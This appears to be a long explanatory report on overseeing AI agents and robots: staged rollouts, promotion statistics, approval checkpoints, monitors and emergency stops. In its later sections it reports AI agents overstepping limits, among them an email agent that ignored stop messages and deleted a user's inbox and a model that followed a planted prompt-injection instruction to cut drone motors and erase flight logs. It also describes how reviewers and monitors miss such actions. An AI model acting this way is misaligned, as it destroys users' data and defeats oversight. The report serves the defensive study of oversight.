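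*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, a critical reanalysis by Leeman, Liu and colleagues (March 2024), disputed both the A-Lab team's identification of the compounds and its claim that they were new. The team acknowledged these concerns in a 2026 *Author Correction*. According to Briefly's summary of the notice, *Author correction*, a manual reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, and the team removed the other four from its count as inconclusive. The team also clarified that "new" meant new to its prediction system, not necessarily to science.

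The correction shows only that the evidence couldn't establish whether the four syntheses had succeeded. A judge for this kind of work needs an "inconclusive" verdict, or it will have to label doubtful results as successes or failures. Checking novelty requires a separate search of earlier work, because even a perfect measurement of a compound can't show whether someone has made it before.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) checked the result of an agent's work more directly. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a pipetting robot to join pieces of DNA into a ring called a plasmid. A person gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, photographs of the robot's deck and the locations of the ingredients, and the model calculated the volumes. When a script didn't compile, the person passed the error message back to the model, but changed nothing once the script ran.

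In the simulated version of the task, software checked whether a script used the right volumes, transfers and heating steps. For the physical test, the team put the assembled DNA into bacteria, grew copies and sequenced the whole plasmid. This could expose mistakes that checking the script would miss, such as a mislabelled tube or a failed reaction. All three experiments produced the expected sequence.

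Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. This was also an easy case, because the team used a commercial kit with a test piece of DNA supplied by the manufacturer. A correct sequence from the copies grown in bacteria shows that some of the DNA had joined correctly, but not how much of the original mixture had. A laboratory that wanted to use the mixture directly would have to measure that proportion separately.

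## Staged rollouts from observation to full authority

Trials show how an agent handles the situations that a tester thought to set up. To find out about the others, the operator has to let the agent near the real work, and a staged rollout limits the damage while that happens. Most rollouts follow some version of these stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the operator learns | What stays unknown |
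|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reads live data and makes predictions | Whether it interprets real inputs correctly | Which actions it would choose |
| Shadow mode | Proposes actions while a person does the work | How often, and where, its choices differ from the person's | What its own actions would cause |
| Supervised work | Acts on a narrow set of tasks while someone watches | How the real system responds | How it does on other tasks, or with nobody there to correct it |
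| Limited release | Handles a small share of the ordinary work | Failure rates and costs in normal use | Rare failures, and problems that appear only at scale |
| Full authority | Does all the work within its scope | Rare failures, as they happen | How it will behave after the model or the setting changes |

Suppose a robot will carry sample plates between laboratory machines 2,000 times a day. At the observation stage, its software might predict which machine will be free next. The operator can check these predictions fairly because making them doesn't change anything in the room. But software that predicts correctly may still choose a bad way to pick up a plate.

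When the robot starts moving plates under supervision, the operator has to count every correction by the supervisor as a failure. Otherwise an alert supervisor will make a clumsy robot look safe, and the failures will appear only after the supervisor has left. In limited release, the robot should get a random share of the plates, because if the staff give it the easy ones, its failure rate will apply only to those.

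### Why shadow mode can't test consequences

In shadow mode, the agent receives the same information as the person doing the job and proposes an action, but only the person acts. Software records and compares both choices. The agent's proposals can't do harm, so an operator can run the agent on real work for months.

For the same reason, shadow mode never shows what would have happened if the agent had acted. Suppose a technician notices that a plate is tilted in its holder and straightens it before picking it up, while the agent proposes picking it up as it is. The log records the disagreement and the technician's successful move, but nobody finds out whether the robot would have dropped the plate.

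When the agent and the technician choose the same action, the outcome is evidence about the agent's choice, but only in situations that the technician's earlier choices led to. If the agent differs from the technician on 1% of steps, a job of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no differences. After the first difference, the remaining images in the log might show the room in a state that the agent's actions would not have produced. More months of shadow mode don't solve this, because they only add records of what happened after the technician's choices. This is why the endoscope controller that looked sound in replay lunged on every physical attempt.

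The agreement rate can mislead in other ways too. An agent that agrees with the technician on 98% of 10,000 decisions still disagrees on 200. The agent may have been right in some of those cases, and in one it may have proposed pushing a plate into a closed machine. Someone has to review them, preferably without knowing which proposal came from the agent. The technician also shouldn't see the agent's proposals before acting, since people may follow a suggestion they would not have thought of, which would inflate the agreement rate.

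### A promotion rule with numbers

An operator should write down the conditions for promotion before a stage begins, because it is tempting to excuse a failure afterwards. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the plate robot fails on fewer than 1% of its moves, where a failure is a misplaced plate or a correction by the supervisor. About 300 moves without a failure would be enough, by the 3/n rule. But a good robot, one that fails on only 0.2% of moves, would have a 45% chance of failing at least once in that many. Allowing a failure or two takes more moves but rejects fewer good robots:

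| Failures allowed | Moves needed | Chance that a robot with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

An operator who allows one failure could adopt this rule:

1. The robot makes 473 moves under supervision. It goes on to limited release if it has failed at most once and has not lost a sample.
2. In limited release it makes 3,000 moves, which takes 30 days at 5% of the laboratory's work. It gets full authority if it has still not lost a sample.
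3. Four failures within any block of 500 moves send it back to supervised work.
4. A single lost sample, or any change to the model, also sends it back, and the count restarts from zero.

If the moves are independent, the third condition would wrongly send back a robot with a 0.2% failure rate after about 2% of blocks. If the failure rate rose to 2%, the condition would catch the rise within one block 99% of the time, but only about 74% of the time if the rate rose to 1%.

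The rule gives much weaker assurance about lost samples. A clean record over 3,000 moves is compatible with a loss rate of 0.1%, which would mean two lost samples a day at full authority. To show that the robot loses less than one sample a year, the operator would need about 2.2 million clean moves, or three years of the laboratory's entire workload. The last promotion therefore always carries some risk of failures too rare to have appeared yet. For the actions that could do the most damage, the operator may keep requiring approval for each one even after the robot has passed.

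### Promoting as soon as a test passes

The operator also has to decide in advance when to look at the results. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, simulated the choice between a robot policy and a new version, both with a 56.5% success rate. The simulation compared them after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, and promoted the new version as soon as an ordinary statistical test found a significant gain. It falsely promoted the new version in 16.1% of runs, about three times the intended 5%.

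Yu compared this with stricter rules:

| Rule | False promotions | Chance of promoting a version that is 8 points better | Average episodes before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, repeated | 16.1% | Not given | Not given |
| A gain of at least 12 points | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| Betting test | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Mixture sequential test | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The last two rules stay valid however often the operator checks the results, and the betting test is the pass-or-fail version of N-SCORE. Both rules need far more episodes than the fixed margin. Extra episodes are easy to run in a simulator, but 700 real episodes at two and a half minutes each would take about 29 hours of labour. That labour is probably worthwhile for an agent whose mistakes are hard to undo, since a false promotion gives a worse agent more authority.

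These guarantees depend on testing both versions from the same starting positions. When Yu gave each version its own source of random variation, as could happen if an operator tested them on different days, false promotions rose to between 12% and 50%, even with the betting test.

Yu had seen the problem in an actual training campaign, which was also run in simulation. An AI agent spent 27 rounds trying to improve a policy. In an early round, one version scored 63% over 100 episodes, and no later version beat that score. The same version averaged 56.5% over 1,200 episodes, so most of its apparent lead was luck. Yu calculates that picking the best of 27 such scores overstates the winner's success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average.

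Careful promotion does not necessarily find the best version, though. Yu also tested eight saved versions of another policy. On tasks not used for selection, the last version succeeded 60% of the time, while the versions chosen by the promotion rules averaged between 50% and 54%. Yu expects the rules to do better than keeping the latest version when a policy gets worse late in training, which is the case an operator has to worry about.

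Some developers deliberately use a loose rule for accepting changes. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a new version of the software around a robot agent replaces the old one if it passes at least three more validation episodes and has no more unsafe ones. A change with no real effect passes this test about 28% of the time. If the developers tried ten such changes with independent results, there would be a 96% chance that at least one passed. They use the rule only to decide what to keep during development, and base their claims on separate tests. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but an operator who used the same rule to expand an agent's authority would soon give more authority to versions that had passed by chance.

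In the same project, steady totals hid this noise. Three identical runs passed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but 20 tasks changed result between runs. An operator who saw only the totals could easily conclude that the agent was consistent, when it was unreliable on more than a third of the tasks.

Agents that change their own software make false promotions more likely because they can propose so many changes. In one test in *PACE* (2026), accepting every apparent improvement raised the agent's score by 0.18, but a later audit found that 17% of the accepted changes were harmful. Using a statistical test that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly gave a smaller gain of 0.14, with no false acceptances. In a noisier setting, accepting every apparent improvement let through 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit found that at least 72% of them were not real improvements.

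Reusing the same test for every promotion can let a proposer get a worthless change accepted. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves this for one family of promotion rules, even if the proposer learns only whether each earlier change passed. It can happen when the threshold for promotion doesn't rise fast enough with the number of promotions. The proof concerns partial-credit scores and does not cover every pass-or-fail rule. Even so, an operator should keep some tasks for the final decision and never use them during development.

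### Driving without a safety driver

Self-driving cars have gone through these stages in public, on a far larger scale than any laboratory robot. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, began giving the public rides around Phoenix in 2017 with a safety driver who could take over. Later that year it started testing there with nobody in the driver's seat, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public. In San Francisco it repeated the stages, with safety drivers in 2021, employees riding in driverless cars in 2022, then selected members of the public, and finally anyone from June 2024. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service.

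Waymo has published the kinds of evidence it considers before approving a new software release, including collision-avoidance tests, predicted crash risk, compliance with traffic rules and problems found on the road. It does not publish the scores a release has to reach, so outsiders can't check whether a particular release met them.

By June 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a safety driver. Waymo calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 80% fewer crashes involving any injury. This is strong evidence about injuries, but the mileage was too low to compare deaths alone. American drivers average only about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate would take about 250 million miles even without a single death. The miles also come from many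 software releases, so the average is weaker evidence about the newest one.

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had to give authority back. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet there. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, but then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

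The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. It returned to human driving and supervised tests in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, and the Cruise car's software had mistaken this collision for a side impact. A test programme could easily include thousands of ordinary stops but none with a person under the car. The case also shows that a rule returning an agent to an earlier stage after one serious accident works only if the people running the rollout report the accident honestly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

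### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

Much less information is usually available about factory trials. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. One AI model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) calls the project a proof of concept.

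Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people had to help them, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*. It also left out the number of attempts, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out, which makes the 96% success rate hard to interpret. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could be as low as 80%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would put it between about 95% and 97%.

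The meaning of the 96% success rate also depends on whether an attempt was one bracket or a whole container. If an attempt was one bracket and a container held ten, the robots would fill only about two-thirds of the containers without a mistake. The missing figure for human help matters even more, because a robot that succeeds 96% of the time with a person correcting its mistakes is still at the supervised stage.

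Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line, as 宋 reported in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). This is encouraging, since many policies do much worse after such a move, but Cardenas gave no figures and his company has a commercial interest in reporting good results.

The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If all 1,000 robots each made 1,000 picks a day, an accident that happens once in a million picks would happen about once a day on average. A trial with a few robots would be very unlikely to include one.

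### Thousands of reactions in an autonomous laboratory

Laboratories can collect large numbers of results quickly when each experiment uses very little material. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated biology laboratories, reported running more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots prepared the mixtures and measured the results, which GPT-5 used to design the next round. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method.

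People still prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the equipment and improved the laboratory's procedures. Software checked GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them, to block experiments the laboratory couldn't carry out. The model therefore had wide authority over what to mix but very little over how the machines worked. That division makes sense, because a bad recipe wastes a tiny amount of liquid, while a bad machine command could stop the whole laboratory.

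The 36,000 reactions are also weaker evidence about faults that affect many reactions at once. A blocked dispenser or a mislabelled bottle can spoil a whole plate, so there were at most 580 trials for faults like these, and a record with no failures would limit their rate only to about 0.5%. If every reaction were an independent trial, the same record would limit the rate to about 0.01%. The campaign also made one protein with one type of reaction, so an operator who wanted to let the same agent work with scarce patient samples would have to start again from an early stage.

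### When the model changes

A staged rollout assumes that the agent stays the same throughout, which is often false in robotics. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026)), just over three months after Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) introduced the previous version. If the plate robot's model changed that often, limited release alone would take up about a third of the time before the next version.

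A model update can change an agent's performance substantially. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93% with the new one, and the rate for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%. Almost nothing an operator had learned about how the old model handled toolboxes would apply to the new one. These are improvements, but an update that helps with most tasks can still make performance worse on another.

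Yu's system handles this by linking each measured success rate to the exact version that earned it. When a developer retrains a policy, its old score no longer applies, and the system won't use the policy unsupervised until someone retests it. This is the right default, but the rule has never been triggered in a real run. It would presumably miss a change that a supplier made without renaming the model, so an operator who rents a model should insist on a fixed version or notice of every change.

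Repeating the whole rollout after each small update could make it impossible to install urgent fixes. A practical compromise is to rerun every earlier failure in simulation, run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one, and then repeat the supervised stage. The old version stays in charge until the new one has passed. Li and colleagues observe that programs for robots are becoming easy to write while trustworthy evidence about them remains hard to get, and this will affect operators most when they update. If new versions arrive faster than anyone can test them, the operator has to skip some so that every version it installs has been through all the tests.

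### When the work changes

Each wider stage also adds new conditions. Waymo's cars drove on city streets for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Miles driven on city streets are poor evidence of how the cars will perform on freeways, where a car that stops because of a fault may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

Some conditions arise only when many agents are deployed. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm first. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service.

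A few cars could have passed the same lights for months without overloading anyone. The operator can test for this kind of failure before promotion by having many agents request help at once, in simulation or with the vehicles parked. For the plate robot, the operator could stop every machine in the laboratory at the same time and measure how long the staff take to deal with the alarms.

Returning an agent to an earlier stage gets harder as it takes over more of the work. When a laboratory robot makes 5% of the moves, technicians can easily take back its 100 plates a day. A year after the robot gets full authority, the laboratory may have only enough technicians to move a few hundred plates a day, and the rest of the samples could spoil while the robot is out of service. The operator should therefore rehearse the return before granting full authority, by switching the robot off on an ordinary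 working day and measuring how much of the work people can still do.

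## Human checkpoints and automatic stops

An operator may keep human checkpoints for an agent's riskiest actions even after the agent has passed every stage of a rollout. An automatic stop is a program or device that blocks the agent or halts its equipment without human approval. People can notice dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but they get tired, trust the agent too much and aren't always on duty.

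### Where to put a checkpoint

Suppose an agent is going to dilute a patient's samples, add a reagent and heat the mixture. A chemist could review the whole plan before the agent starts, or approve each risky action just before it happens. The chemist could also check the work between stages, for example by measuring the diluted samples before the agent adds the reagent.

Plans are easy to change, and people seem to read them more critically than single requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to carry out one action. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, since a plan gives people more to disagree with. Early review still makes sense, because in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the original error typically came in the first fifth of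 the run.

The chemist can't tell from a plan that one of the tubes will turn out to be half empty. In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A later checkpoint lets a person use such evidence, as long as the request includes it. But asking before every risky action can mean hundreds of requests. The best single checkpoint for the chemist is probably just before the reagent goes in, when the measurements are available and the samples are still usable.

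### When asking is worth it

Suppose an action has a chance p of being wrong, and a mistake costs L. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share c of the mistakes reduces it to p × L × (1 − c), but asking costs k. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

p × L × c > k

The cost k includes the reviewer's time, the delay and the good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Here are two invented cases:

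| | Renaming a shared file | Using the last of a patient's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong (p) | 2% | 1% |
| Loss if it is wrong (L) | $5 | $20,000 |
| Share of mistakes the reviewer catches (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Expected saving (p × L × c) | $0.05 | $100 |
| Cost of asking (k) | $1 | $20 |

The agent should rename the file without asking, but should ask about the sample. Whether it should ask about the sample depends heavily on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If the reviewer caught only 5% of them, asking would reduce the expected loss by $10 and cost $20. Dropping the checkpoint would then be cheaper, but the action would still be unsafe, with an expected loss of $200 without the reviewer and $190 with them. The operator would need a better reviewer or a limit that rules the action out.

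### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request would not have run anything dangerous.

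Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. For the patient's sample, 50 earlier requests would therefore cut the expected saving from $34 to $10, and they would also take time to answer. Under the five-class scheme that Waghmare and Sufi replayed on recorded runs, an agent would reach 50 requests in fewer than 250 calls.

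An automatic reviewer, a language model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so also requiring a tired person's approval would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6%. Someone who saw only the few commands on which the model had low confidence might add more, but the study didn't test this.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. In Anthropic's earlier test, the automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

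Supervision also changes with experience. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's autonomy study, says new users let the agent run a whole session without approvals about 20% of the time, while users with about 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. The share of work steps that users interrupt also rises, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to rely less on approvals and more on watching the agent. This works when a person can see a mistake developing and undo it, but the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds, which left little time to intervene.

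Some users require approval only for the work that matters most. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent write code without approval but approves each action when the work involves other teams, such as reviewing a colleague's code.

Unlike a coding reviewer, who sees only a screen, a laboratory operator can also look at the bench. In the PRISM tests, a researcher caught the sealed plate that the digital twin had missed, but one catch doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers miss. A laboratory could measure this by occasionally adding a wrong request to the ordinary queue, such as putting a plate into a closed machine, and making sure it can't run even if the reviewer approves it.

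### What the reviewer should see

Giving reviewers more time to check may not be enough. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people to judge GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. They read each answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online, and then gave their own.

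Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong, often because they found nothing to contradict an answer and took this as support for it. They were right about 74% of the time, while accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have made them right 75% of the time. Half of them also had a checklist written by GPT-4, which didn't improve their accuracy.

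The model is old and the participants weren't experts. A chemist reviewing a familiar reaction should do better, but might not if the agent's plan relied on a field the chemist didn't know.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller experiment in a longer version of the paper, in which some participants first read arguments for both possible answers. These participants were right more often than the others when the model was wrong, but they were not clearly more accurate overall. A request for approval could therefore include the best case against the action as well as the agent's reasons for it.

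An agent's explanation of its actions can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic hides these explanations from its automatic reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, and it got worse at catching overreach when Anthropic added the explanations and the tools' replies. A human reviewer needs more context, but could look at the exact command, a fresh dry run and a current camera image before reading the agent's explanation.

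### When nobody answers

The operator has to decide in advance what the agent does when a human reviewer doesn't respond. If the action is irreversible, the agent should treat no response as a refusal, since otherwise the action would go ahead unreviewed whenever the reviewer is asleep. Anthropic's coding software asks a person after the automatic reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running with nobody to ask, it ends the process.

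Stopping a program that edits files is usually safe, but stopping a laboratory agent might leave a hot mixture on a heater. Even pausing for approval can ruin a sample that has to stay cold. Checkpoints should therefore come when the equipment can safely wait, and each approval request should state how long that is. If no one responds in time, a fixed procedure should take over, such as returning the samples to the refrigerator.

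Testers can easily forget to check what an agent does when nobody answers its request for permission. In the robot tests in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the testers told the model to proceed whenever it asked. That made the runs comparable, but an operator should also leave a request unanswered overnight.

### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent to a personal email account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents on the user's own computer. Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox.

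The real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation by replacing earlier messages with a summary. A blog post by Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that the instruction got lost in the process. The agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked it from a phone what it was doing, then told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02 and 6:03. It carried on until Yue ran to the computer and shut down its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the whole inbox.

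The messages from the phone were text for the model to read, so they could work only if the model followed them. Shutting down the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model's response. Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote that it had saved a hard rule in its memory requiring it to get approval first. That rule is also text, and could get lost or ignored in the same way.

An account that could read and label emails but not delete them would have prevented the loss, because the email server would have refused every deletion. A rate limit would have reduced the loss. At five deletions a minute, the agent could have removed about 15 emails between Yue's first message and the last. The problem did not appear in the test inbox because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so testers should also run sessions long enough to push early instructions out of the conversation.

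### Limits the model can't change

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between a model's restraint and an outside limit. It introduces DroneServer, which lets a language model fly a drone by choosing from 98 tools. Before passing on a command, the server checks it against fixed limits on height, speed and position. The position limit is a geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross.

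In 110 simulated trials, eleven models received an order to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the fence. The model declined in 48 trials. In the other 62 it sent the command, and the server refused it every time. Only those 62 trials tested the fence, so reporting that no drone escaped in 110 attempts would overstate how thoroughly it was tested.

DroneServer also has a confirmation step for dangerous commands such as cutting the motors. It sends the model a warning with a one-time code and carries out the command only if the model repeats it with the code. Ramos Silva and Burke planted a malicious instruction to cut the motors and erase the flight logs. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning switched off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, and erased the logs in six. The simulated drone was on the ground each time. The step rejected invented codes, but it couldn't stop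 a model that was following the planted instruction. To do that, the code would have to go to a person through a channel the agent can't read.

Fixed limits can contain mistakes too. During testing, Ramos Silva and Burke found and repaired a height check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. The fence also covers only commands that go through the server, so another program connected to the drone could bypass it.

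Agents can still finish their work when limits are enforced. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested pairs of agents in which one could make the other miss a deadline by going beyond its assignment. Without enforcement, an agent overstepped in 27 of 40 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2. With enforcement outside the model, no such action got through, and both agents finished in all 40 episodes with each model, up from 16 with Claude and 21 with DeepSeek. However, both jobs were possible within the limits. An agent whose job requires crossing a limit will fail, and then a person has to decide whether the limit or the job is wrong.

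### Checking each robot action

A geofence can keep a robot arm away from a wall, but it can't detect hazards that depend on what the objects are, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. LEASH, Zhu and colleagues' system, uses a fast AI model to score the safety of each proposal from camera images. The model checks the task before planning starts and each action before it begins. During long actions, it checks again just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something. Each approval covers only what the model has just reviewed, much like the release tokens in the trapped-ion laboratory.

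Zhu and colleagues ran each of 92 simulated tasks three times. They counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Model controlling the robot | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH | Safe successes without LEASH | Safe successes with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
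| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |

The improvement added only about four seconds to an average run of 245 seconds for the two strongest OpenAI models, Astra and Sol. But LEASH also gave the controlling model a list of safety rules that it didn't have in the comparison runs, so it's unclear from the totals how much of the improvement came from the checks. Judging from the logs, both helped. When the task itself was harmful, the first check blocked about half of the unsafe requests, and the controlling model refused the rest.

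GPT-6 Luna remained dangerous partly because it proposed more unsafe actions. If a check misses 5% of unsafe actions, an agent that proposes one has a 5% chance of getting it through, while an agent that proposes ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Some of Luna's harm also came from clumsy movement, such as knocking things over or colliding with people, which a check on the intended action may not prevent. An outside check therefore can't make every agent safe enough to use. Zhu and colleagues left Luna out of the physical tests after it moved the arm unpredictably.

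On a real arm, Astra, Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm with LEASH in 13 runs each. For each model, that result is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. All four safely completed the same 11 tasks but did not complete the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife. In simulation, Astra and Sol had rarely declined such tasks, so a developer relying on simulated results would have overestimated how useful these robots are around people.

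### What false alarms cost

Some monitors track a robot while it works and stop it when the attempt seems to be failing. Stopping early avoids running the rest of an attempt that would have failed, but if the alarm is false, the robot abandons a good attempt and has to reset and start again.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculates how many false alarms a monitor can raise before its stops do more harm than good. Even for a monitor that catches every failure, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was 2.78% to 3.32% with one robot policy and 2.02% to 2.39% with another. These limits are low because most attempts succeed. If 95 of 100 attempts succeed, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about as many false alarms as there are failures to catch.

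Real monitors have a lower break-even false-alarm rate, above which they do more harm than good, than a perfect detector does, because they miss some failures and detect others late. One monitor caught 88% of the first policy's failures, on average 133 steps into the attempt. Its break-even rate was 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. For a weaker policy that failed more often, a perfect detector's break-even rate was about 10%.

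The calculation is based on the length of the attempts, so it leaves out damage. Suppose a correct alarm saves one minute and a false alarm wastes one minute. The monitor then saves time overall as long as correct alarms outnumber false ones. If each failure would also break a vial that takes an hour to replace, the operator could accept about 60 false alarms for every failure caught, provided the alarm comes before the vial breaks.

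False alarms do much less harm when the check comes before the action. Anthropic's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a test of 10,000, but the agent could usually find another way. A robot has fewer options if a false alarm stops it after it has picked up a flask.

### Stopping without causing an accident

Cutting the power to everything is often the wrong way to stop a machine:

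| Situation | What can happen if everything halts | A safer stop |
|---|---|---|
| A reaction that gives off heat | The mixture keeps heating up with no cooling or stirring | Turn off the heater and stop adding chemicals, but keep cooling and stirring |
| An arm holding a flask | A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops the flask | Keep the grip and lower the flask onto a clear surface |
| A drone in flight | The drone falls | Land or return to the starting point |

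The safest response also changes as the work proceeds. An agent running a chemical reaction can wait before adding the last chemical, but after that, finishing the reaction may be safer than interrupting it. A robot arm that has lifted a load over a person shouldn't lower it straight down, and may have to hold still until the person moves.

DroneServer treats recovery commands differently from other commands. Landing and returning need no confirmation code, and the server never limits how often the model can request them. If the drone's position data is out of date, the server refuses commands that start a movement or add energy, but still allows those that bring the drone back. A similar rule in a laboratory would let an agent turn a heater down at any time but require a check before turning it up.

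The model shouldn't be responsible for an emergency stop. Ramos Silva and Burke found that a model's typical response took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, with no upper limit on how long a response could take, and that cutting the motors through the confirmation step took at least two responses. They conclude that emergency stops need separate, predictable mechanisms. During their real flights, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors directly. That was a reasonable last resort for small drones in netted cages with a three-metre height limit, but cutting the motors above a crowd could cause an accident.

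An operator should test the stop at every stage of the job, using water in place of reactive chemicals and a soft weight in place of a fragile load. The operator should test it both by pressing the stop button and by disconnecting the agent, because a stop that depends on a final message from the agent will fail if the agent crashes before sending it.
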